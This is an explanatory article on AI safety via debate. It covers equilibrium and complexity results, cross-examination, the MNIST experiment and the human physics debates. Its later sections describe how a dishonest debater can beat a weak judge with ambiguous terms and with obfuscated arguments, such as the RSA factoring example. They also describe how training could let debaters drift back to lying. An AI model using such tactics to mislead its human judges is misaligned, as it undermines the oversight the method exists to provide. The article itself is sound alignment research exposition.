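# AI safety via debate: equilibrium results and computationally bounded debaters

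## The debate game and the ideas needed to analyse it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people can neither find nor check without help. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which defines it as a game with fixed rules.

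Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge directly. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn them by imitation. People cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but they can still recognise success. In harder cases they can do neither, as when a proof runs to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. A second system could point out flaws in the first system's answer, but the alleged flaws may be spurious, and somebody has to point that out too. In a debate, the two systems trade objections until the point still in dispute is small enough for the judge to decide.

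### The rules

Call the debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of the game runs as follows.

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

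The judge's instruction might be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Over many games, training shifts the debaters towards whatever wins. The debaters need to play the full game only during training. Afterwards, a user can ask the system a question and take its opening answer. Because human time is expensive, a model trained on human verdicts can replace the human judge in most games.

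Neither debater is assigned a side to defend, so both may argue for the same answer, and neither has the job of fooling the judge. The debaters' rewards in step 5 are strictly opposed by design. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent.

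The running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge then favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further statement that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge's confidence is not a reason to end the debate, since the judge could have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

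This exchange leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there. All the possible points and replies form a tree, with a branch wherever a debater could have said something else. The full justification for the right answer is the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. With ten possible replies at each of twenty turns, there are 10²⁰ such paths.

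That path is evidence about the other paths because strong opponents chose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell which opening move is best but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters, and that score is evidence about the moves. A debater who changes their answer must therefore also lose. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska.

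A debater's win is strong evidence for its answer only if its opponent was good at finding flaws. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between people to test the rules, described one debater as holding a tree of claims and the other as searching it for a flawed leaf. A leaf is a claim simple enough for a person to check. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident in the whole tree, provided that the searcher would have found a flaw if there were one.

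### What has to hold for honesty to win

The method depends on the claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true is an empirical matter, and the answer may vary with the judge and the question.

A game with photographs gives some reason to believe it. Both debaters see a picture of a cat, the judge sees nothing, and each debater may reveal a single pixel to the judge, which neither can fake. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it and tends to require another, until the judge can decide by looking at one pixel. When Irving and colleagues played this informally, the honest player usually won.

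Photographs are an easy case, though. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge is inclined to believe, Bob's refutation may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Barnes raised a different difficulty in conversation with Filan. A model may have learned something only as a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data, and no short argument connects such a claim to anything a judge can check.

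Suppose the central claim is true. Two further hopes still need separate support. One concerns the game itself: that in every equilibrium (a term defined below) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The other concerns training: that gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher reward, finds something close to such an equilibrium and stays there. A game could have nothing but honest equilibria while training circles round them for ever. Irving and colleagues describe how that might happen. Both debaters learn honesty; with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them; then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle down. Nor had they a solid argument that debaters who play only approximately optimally, as any real ones will, stay honest. (They also hoped that debate would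 cost little in capability, which is a question about its price and not about honesty.)

### Equilibria

Game theory lets us state the first of these hopes precisely. In the table below, Alice either tells the truth or lies, and Bob either searches her argument for a flaw or does not. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second, with numbers invented for illustration.

| | Bob searches | Bob does not search |
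|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice lies** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is a *zero-sum game*, because the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is an equilibrium for Alice to tell the truth and Bob to search, because Alice's payoff would fall from 0 to −1 if she lied and Bob would gain nothing by not searching. If Bob doesn't search, telling the truth is no longer part of an equilibrium, because Alice could get a payoff of 1 by lying.

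Players may also randomise. If Bob searches with probability p, a lie earns Alice (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, so truth is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. Alice cannot lie even occasionally in equilibrium, because Bob's best reply would be to search every time, and she would then lose 1 by lying. Every Nash equilibrium of this game therefore has a truthful Alice, which is the property we hope debate has. The game also illustrates the worry about training, because Bob earns 0 against a truthful Alice whether he searches or not. His reward gives him no incentive to keep searching, and once p falls below one half, Alice again does better by lying.

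A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the opponent does. Bob has one in this table, since searching never gives him a lower payoff than not searching and gives him a higher one when Alice lies. Alice has none, because she does better by telling the truth if Bob searches and by lying if he doesn't. A proof that honesty is dominant would be more useful than a proof that it is an equilibrium strategy, because the honest player would not have to predict what the opponent will do.

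The order of moves can matter too. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy first, choosing the one that gives it the highest payoff given that the follower will see it and respond optimally. Suppose Alice chooses between a vague and a precise argument, Bob chooses between dismissing it and examining it, and their payoffs no longer sum to zero.

| | Bob dismisses | Bob examines |
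|---|---|---|
| **Alice is vague** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Alice is precise** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, vagueness is Alice's dominant strategy, since it earns her 2 rather than 1 if Bob dismisses the argument and 4 rather than 3 if he examines it. Bob foresees this and dismisses the argument, so Alice gets 2. If Alice instead commits to a row before Bob chooses, a vague argument still earns her 2, but a precise one leads Bob to examine it and earns her 3. She therefore commits to precision, and "precise, examines" is the Stackelberg equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier zero-sum table, Alice gains nothing by moving first, because the most she can guarantee herself is still 0.

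None of these definitions limits how much computation a player can use. *Optimal play* in a debate means that neither debater could do better against a best-playing opponent, however much computation that takes.

### P, NP, PSPACE and oracles

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, helps analyse how much a weak judge can learn from such play. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", since exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

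*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. One example is whether a chain of friendships links two users of a social network. An algorithm can start with one user, mark that user's friends, then their friends, and so on until it reaches the other user or has no one left to mark.

*NP* is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a "yes", given the right piece of evidence. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow offers an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): does Facebook contain 300 users who are all friends with each other? Anyone who receives a list of 300 names can verify it by looking up 44,850 pairs. For finding the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. (In the formal version, the size of the group is part of the question.)

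*PSPACE* is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A list of winning moves doesn't prove this, because the opponent might have replied differently, and a strategy that covers every reply can be exponentially long. But a program can check the possible games one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. A program can also try every possible piece of evidence for an NP question this way, so PSPACE contains NP, which in turn contains P.

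Irving and colleagues liken P to the tasks that people can demonstrate and NP to those that people can only judge. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, since their theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in that class when the debaters play optimally. This is impressive only if PSPACE is larger than P, since otherwise a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer the same questions without a debate.

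Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. A proof that P differs from NP would be enough, but that problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow expressed the opinion in Computational Complexity that no good approach to it exists. Anthropic had just proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the ordinary complexity classes.

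Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* that a computation of t steps on a standard model of a computer needs only about √(t log t) memory. The best earlier bound, which had stood for fifty years, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about six million memory cells and the old one 25 billion. Lowering the exponent of t from one half to arbitrarily close to zero would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

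Even if a problem is outside P, it may not require fully exponential time. An OpenAI proof from October 2026 gives an algorithm for k-SAT, a central family of NP problems in logic, that beats every bound of the form 2ᶜⁿ with c a positive constant. Fortnow discusses the proof in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, and it does not improve the running time for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman.

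An *oracle* is a black box that answers one kind of question, each in a single step. Theorists give an algorithm access to an oracle and count the queries. In the analysis of debate, an oracle can represent human judgment, which nobody knows how to write as a program. Each query to a human-judgment oracle returns the human verdict on one simple question, such as whether a particular traveller would prefer a week in Bali to a week in Alaska. The number of queries measures how much human judgment a protocol uses.

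### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol works if it has two properties, completeness and soundness, which come from the theory of proofs in which a powerful prover addresses a limited verifier. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice who defends a correct claim does well against every opponent. *Soundness* means that an Alice who defends a wrong claim does badly against a suitable Bob, however she argues. For example, a protocol might guarantee that Alice wins with probability at least 2/3 when she is honest and right, and at most 1/3 when she is wrong and Bob plays well. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other, because a judge who always sided with Alice would give perfect completeness and one who always sided with Bob would give perfect soundness.

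Neither definition limits how much computation the honest Alice or the suitable Bob may need. If only a Bob with unlimited computation can expose a false argument, soundness holds formally, but a real opponent still loses. This happens with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

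## The 2018 result that optimal debate decides PSPACE

Irving and colleagues model a debate over a yes-or-no question q, in which Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. Both have unlimited computation. An algorithm H replaces the human judge. It reads q and all the debaters' statements, runs in polynomial time, and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose H and a number of statements polynomial in the length of q so that, under optimal play, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

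### Debates as formulas

If Alice makes a single statement x and Bob says nothing, she can win if some x leads the judge to return 1. In logical notation this is ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". If Bob may answer with y, Alice needs an x for which the judge returns 1 whatever Bob answers, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". This lets a judge who can compare any two vacation destinations decide whether the best one is in Alaska. Alice names a place there, Bob names the best alternative he can find, and the judge compares the two.

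Each further statement adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob.

| Number of statements | Alice can win if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) | Σ₂P |
| k, the same for every question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …), with k quantifiers | ΣₖP |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of quantifiers form the *polynomial hierarchy*. A debate of ten statements reaches the tenth level, however long the question is. Covering all of PSPACE requires the number of statements to grow with the length of the question.

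Optimal play determines whether the formula is true, as can be shown by working backward from the last statement. The last speaker wins if some statement would lead H to rule in their favor, and loses otherwise. The previous speaker can therefore tell which of their own statements lead to a win, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier statement, back to the first. Either Alice has an opening statement that lets her win however Bob replies, and the formula is true, or Bob can win against every opening, and it is false.

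### The proof

The remaining step is to show that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind. Irving and colleagues cite a textbook for this step. *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, gives the full argument, which translates directly into a debate.

Suppose a program decides the problem using a polynomial amount of memory. A *configuration* of the program consists of the contents of its memory and its current position in its instructions. If a configuration is s bits long, there are at most 2ˢ different ones. A program that repeats a configuration loops forever, so a program that halts must do so within 2ˢ steps. The answer to q is therefore yes exactly when the starting configuration leads to an accepting one within 2ˢ steps. Alice and Bob debate that claim as follows.

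1. Alice names an accepting snapshot B and claims that the starting snapshot A leads to B within 2ˢ steps.
2. She names a snapshot M that the program supposedly reaches halfway.
3. Bob disputes one half: either that A leads to M, or that M leads to B, within half the number of steps.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on the disputed half until the claim covers a single step of the program.
5. The judge checks whether the program's rules allow that step.

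If Alice's claim is true, she can choose M to be the snapshot that the program actually reaches halfway. Both halves are then true, so she can keep making true claims in every round and win. If her claim is false, no choice of M makes both halves true, because together they would make the original claim true. Bob can therefore always pick a false half, and he wins when the debate ends at a step that the program cannot take.

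Halving 2ˢ steps down to one takes s rounds. Alice writes roughly s bits per round, so the transcript is about s² bits long, which is polynomial in s. For a program with 1,000-bit snapshots, the debate takes 1,000 rounds and about a million bits, even though the program may run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Conversely, a debate with a polynomial-time judge cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. A program can determine the winner by searching the possible transcripts as it would search possible games of Go. It stores the transcript it is examining and, for each position along it, whether it has found a winning continuation for the player to move. Once it has tried every continuation from a position, it passes the result back one level and reuses the space. A debate of twenty 100-bit statements has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, but the search needs little more than 2,000 bits at a time, plus the judge's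 working memory. Chandra and colleagues prove this direction as well, so the problems such debates can decide are exactly those in PSPACE.

Their paper concerns *alternating machines*, hypothetical computers that can split a computation into branches. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. In polynomial time, such a machine can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. If the number of alternations between the two kinds of step is fixed, it can solve the problems in the polynomial hierarchy. The mathematics was 37 years old when Irving and colleagues applied it to AI training. They interpreted the computation as a debate in which one model chooses among the "at least one" branches, a rival model chooses among the "all" branches, and H is the supervision that people can supply.

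Other theorists had already studied competing provers with a limited verifier. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that such games can decide every problem in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Koller and Megiddo with the earlier proof that the games can decide nothing outside EXP. The games can decide all of EXP, which contains PSPACE, because a prover need not see everything that passes between the verifier and the other prover. Feige and Kilian also showed that if each prover speaks only once, at the same time as the other, the games decide exactly PSPACE. An open debate with one statement from each side can decide only problems in Σ₂P.

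### Counting primes, and what the debaters have to know

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with a debate about how many primes lie below some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she splits the disputed range in two and states a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he disputes. If her two counts do not add up to her previous claim, she loses at once.

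| Round | Disputed range | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 0–7: 4; 8–15: 3 | 4; 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 8–11: 2; 12–15: 1 | 1; 1 | 8–11 |
| 3 | 8–11 | 2 | 8–9: 1; 10–11: 1 | 0; 1 | 8–9 |
| 4 | 8–9 | 1 | 8: 0; 9: 1 | 0; 0 | 9 |

After four rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes from 0 to 7, but at least one half would still have had a false count. If she had claimed six primes in total and given the true count each time, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

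If the limit is 2ⁿ, the debate is about all numbers of up to n bits and takes n rounds. The judge has to add some numbers and test one for primality, both of which can be done in polynomial time. With n = 1,000, a thousand rounds cover about 10³⁰¹ numbers.

The debaters' task is very different, because an honest Alice needs the exact number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before the first round. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for n = 1000. In round 1 she also needs the exact count for one half of the range, and she gets the other by subtraction. In round 2 she needs the count for one half of the half that Bob picked, and so on.

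Bob needs a similar count in every round, because knowing that Alice's total is wrong does not tell him which half is wrong. If he has the true count for the lower half, he can dispute that half when Alice's count differs and the upper half when it matches. Suppose he can test a trillion numbers, about 2⁴⁰, one at a time. The halves only become that small in round 960. He can count directly from then on, but each of his 959 earlier choices depended on an infeasible calculation. A dishonest Alice doesn't need any true counts, because her figures only have to add up.

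The general proof limits the judge to polynomial time but places no limit on the debaters' computation. An honest Alice has to name the snapshot that a program reaches after 2ˢ⁻¹ steps, and Bob has to know whether she named the right one. The proof shows only that a true midpoint or a false half exists, and it relies on optimal players to find it, however much computation that takes.

### What the authors claimed for it

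Irving and colleagues wrote that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only" and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. They argued that the judge's weakness need not be the bottleneck, and that in principle the only limits are the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them. They noted that their theory treats judges as limited but free of error and agents as unlimited, and they did not analyse near-optimal play.

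The order of the quantifiers in the theorem also matters, because each problem can have its own suitable judge. The judge for primes has to add and test for primality, and the judge for Go has to know the rules and count the score. In practice we start with a human judge, who has human habits of mind, and have to find out which problems that judge can settle. Irving and colleagues inferred that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits the method. Only experiments can show whether people are above it.

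Even within PSPACE, the halving debate is poorly suited to simulations that involve chance. It can check a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps only if each step is fully determined by the one before. Suppose the question is about a thousand tosses of a simulated coin, and Alice reports heads every time. Any single toss could have come up heads, so Bob finds no false step to point to, even though the whole sequence is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues note that this does not refute the theorem, because the random numbers can be fixed in advance as part of the question. But the debaters would then have to predict exactly what those numbers lead to, and Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to do this, especially in a chaotic environment. They left finding a natural protocol for random processes as an open problem.

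### Cross-examination and NEXP

Debate can decide only problems in PSPACE because the whole argument has to fit into a transcript of polynomial length. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in debates between people about physics puzzles. A debater might say that an iceberg's "displacement" increases when an air bubble escapes from it, and then take the term to mean that of the ice alone or of the ice and air together, depending on the objection. Defining every such term exactly would have taken more text than the judge could read.

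One of their examples again involves primes. There are four primes up to 10, but the dishonest debater, here Alice, claims there are five. She argues that three are up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". The first count is correct (2, 3 and 5). The second is correct only if "between" includes 5 (5 and 7), but then she has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, she counts nothing twice, but the second count should be one (7). As long as the word stays ambiguous, Alice can use the inclusive reading when Bob attacks the second count and the exclusive reading when he attacks the sum.

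Their remedy is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of Alice each time she makes a statement, and Bob can later question that copy and show its answer to the judge. Because the copy has no access to the later debate, it cannot tailor its answer to Bob's attack. Bob can ask it whether "between" includes 5, then attack whichever part of the argument the answer makes false.

With cross-examination, debate can settle problems in *NEXP*, the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a program can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE. Snapshots of the checking program can be too large to write in the transcript, so without cross-examination Alice can describe the midpoint of the computation only vaguely, and Bob cannot tell which half is false. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved at the very start, for any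 single bit of any snapshot. The answers that the copy gives more than half the time, one for each bit, make up a complete history of the computation, which Alice is committed to although nobody writes it out.

If Alice's conclusion is false, the history contains an illegal step. Bob has unlimited computation, so he knows where the step is and steers the halving towards it. A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If Alice now reports those bits differently, Bob asks the saved copy the same question several times and exposes the contradiction.

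Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. It rewards a debater for agreeing with its own saved copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose but have no private way to agree on one. A result about optimal play is of little use in training if there is no stable pair of strategies to converge to.

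Cross-examination does not relax the assumption about computation either. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that the PSPACE and NEXP results both need debaters without computational limits. They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

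A polynomial transcript can still be far too long for a person to read. The million bits in the example above are about the length of a short book. Irving and colleagues observed that the judge can decide after reading only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how small that part can be. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict under optimal play.

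For n-bit questions, they proved that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE. The idea is to make the judge's own reasoning part of the debate. Since the judge H runs in polynomial time, one can write it as a circuit of m simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one, with m polynomial in n. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit. Bob then points either to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs or to a final output that shows he has won. The new judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the value of that gate and its two inputs. The total is log₂ m + 3. (The paper calls this cross-examination as well. Reading one place in a written-out computation does the same job as asking a saved copy for one bit.)

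The judge cannot do much better than this. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ˡ places it could look. When the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, those places must include all n, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n. The same counting gives a converse. A judge that reads only O(log n) bits can look in only polynomially many places, so one can cut the debate to polynomial length and write the judge's behaviour in a polynomial-size table. The problems that such judges can decide are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*, which is PSPACE with the help of a polynomial-size table that can depend only on the question's length.

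Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a question of a million bits needs around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is closer to the lower bound than to what the protocol guarantees. If the original judge's circuit has m = 1 trillion gates, the formula log₂ m + 3 gives 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but a person might have to think hard about what one of those bits means. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computation, since Bob has to find the one bad gate in a computation about a debate that neither side could feasibly have conducted. The paper lists bounded debaters as an open problem.

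An earlier paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), proved that a judge who tosses a few coins can decide any PSPACE problem, with a bounded chance of error, after reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, and one of them adds a specially encoded proof of who won. This does not contradict the logarithmic lower bound, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend to judges who use randomness. The two results count different bits, since the 1995 model lets the judge read the entire question without counting it, while the 2026 count includes the bits read from the question.

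### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested how honesty fares with a judge that makes mistakes. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both players see the image, but the judge does not. One player must argue for the true digit and the other must lie. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of six (four in another version), and they cannot fake a pixel. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from that many randomly chosen pixels. It sees only the revealed pixels and picks whichever of the two claimed digits fits them better.

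In the main version, the liar must *precommit* by naming the false digit before either player reveals a pixel. In a harder version, the liar names no digit and wins whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits is wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the judge, or the honest player, was right, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
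|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Precommitment accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and for more than two thirds with four. When the liar commits to a false digit in advance, the honest player can choose pixels that distinguish that digit from the true one, such as a 4 from a 9. Otherwise, the honest player has to rule out nine false digits with only two or three pixels, and the liar can switch to whichever digit best fits the revealed pixels. The scoring still favours the liar, because the honest player must win a separate game against each of the nine possible lies for the image to count as a win. Like the vacation debate's rule against switching answers, an early commitment reduces the number of arguments that a short debate has to cover.

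The honest player still lost on about one image in nine in the six-pixel game. Most of the successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. "AI safety via debate" attributes this to the rule that players may reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is often a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, which the honest player was not allowed to show. Better play would not remove this kind of error, because it comes from the rules of the game.

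Both players in this experiment chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and favours the moves that have led to good results. Neither was a trained model. Before every move, the search played out 10,000 continuations and ran the actual judge on each. With six moves, nine lies and three repetitions to reduce noise, that required about 1.6 million evaluations by the judge for one image and one order of play. Players that can test their arguments on the judge that often before committing to them come close to optimal play against that particular judge, including any mistakes it makes.

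The experiment therefore supports the first hope for debate, that honesty wins when both sides play about as well as possible, in a simple game where the debaters' advantage over the judge is that they can see more. A trained debater would have to learn from past games what persuades the judge, then find a good argument about a new question without trying it on the judge first. It could miss the pixel or flaw that would have won.

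## How obfuscated arguments defeat a bounded honest debater

A debater can miss a flaw that would win it the debate because it plays poorly, which more training might fix, or because finding the flaw would take more computation than any real system has. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI encountered the second problem in 2019 and 2020 while testing the rules of the debate game on people.

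### The physics debates

People who knew physics stood in for the AI systems, and people who knew little physics acted as judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require clear concepts but hardly any mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and never lied, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They set the target well above chance because they were looking for rules that put a liar at a systematic disadvantage.

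Crowd workers often judged carelessly, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and missed at least one easy physics problem. These workers read attentively but would still find the debated problems hard.

The first debates were free exchanges of short texts, and they failed even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or reply with another question, until the judge lost track of which objections still stood. The team repeatedly tested the rules by playing debates, and changed them whenever they found a trick that let the dishonest debater win.

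The team replaced free-text debate with structured rounds. In each round, both sides state a few subclaims and object to the other side's, and the next round covers only one disputed subclaim. The team also added cross-examination to deal with shifting meanings. Some dishonest debaters stalled by repeatedly steering the debate to the same question, so the team deducted a few points from a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next. Barnes explained to Filan that a debater who knows of a real flaw regains the points on reaching it, while one who is bluffing never does.

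One trick survived all the changes. The dishonest debater could make a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate. This hurts the honest debater, who has to search for the error without knowing where to look. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally out of reach. Barnes and Christiano later observed that people could create this situation in plain English, in debates about icebergs, and that the resulting arguments were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

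### When an argument is obfuscated

In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is wrong, and the following conditions hold.

- A small number of flawed steps makes the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to hit on a flaw by going through it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The most that Bob can honestly say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

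If Alice did know where the flaw was, Bob would probably know too, because debate training normally pits a model against a copy of itself. Irving has stressed that the theory depends on the debaters being evenly matched. A much stronger Alice could hide a flaw from Bob, and the theory's results would not apply.

Some honest arguments look the same to the judge as obfuscated ones. Suppose both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is right, but also that her argument is long and a few errors anywhere would invalidate it. A dishonest Bob says that it contains errors but that he cannot locate them. The judge cannot test his claim by checking random steps because the argument is too large. Whether or not Alice is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument that Alice says is sound and Bob says probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct if Alice is honest, and almost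 certainly correct if she isn't.

If the judge knew that Bob could find a flaw if there were one, his failure to find one would be evidence for Alice. The problem therefore arises only when an honest Alice cannot convince the judge that Bob could do this. She may not know it herself, or she may know it only from experience with many similar problems, which she cannot lay out in a debate.

The judge has to give up either soundness or completeness. If the judge accepts every argument in which Bob finds no flaw, obfuscated arguments win. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated restores soundness, but honest arguments with the same structure also lose. Barnes described this tradeoff in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), and said she had always regarded the problem as a failure of completeness, because a judge can always be safe by ignoring whatever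 looks suspicious.

### The factoring example

The clearest case comes from cryptography. Let x be the product of two large primes chosen at random. RSA is secure only if nobody can feasibly recover the two primes from x, yet it is easy to show that x is not prime. If an odd number x is prime, then 2ˣ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. For 91, the remainder of 2⁹⁰ is 64, which shows that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this test, but a refinement, the Miller–Rabin test, can make the chance of error as small as one likes in polynomial time.

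Alice and Bob can both run the test, so both know that x is composite, but Alice claims that it is prime. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the following version of her argument.

1. She splits the possible factors of x into q intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor.
2. Bob picks one interval and disputes her denial.
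3. Alice splits that interval into q smaller ones and denies a factor in each.
4. They continue for d rounds, until the interval contains a single number and the judge can divide x by it.

The intervals only need to cover 2 to √x, because the smaller of the two primes must lie in that range. Exactly one of Alice's first q denials is therefore false. If Bob picks any other interval, everything Alice says from then on is true, so he loses.

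With x = 91 and q = 2, Alice claims that there is no factor between 2 and 5 and none between 6 and 9. Bob tries a few divisions, finds the 7 and disputes the second claim. He can't do this with an RSA number. Picking the right interval in every round would reveal the factor digit by digit, so a Bob who could do it reliably could break RSA. Alice needs no knowledge of the factors and almost no computation, because she makes the same claim about every interval.

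Bob can still choose at random. With q = 10 and d = 6, there are a million final intervals and only one contains the factor, so he finds the flaw in one debate out of a million. Training would reward Alice for lying in the other 999,999. Six rounds are enough only for an x of about twelve digits, which any computer can factor immediately. For RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit challenge number, the debate would take more than 300 rounds, and Bob's chance would be below one in 10³⁰⁰.

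*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) formalises the example with one oracle for the judge's knowledge and another for the debaters'. It concludes that Bob has to check every interval, so splitting the argument doesn't save the time it was supposed to save.

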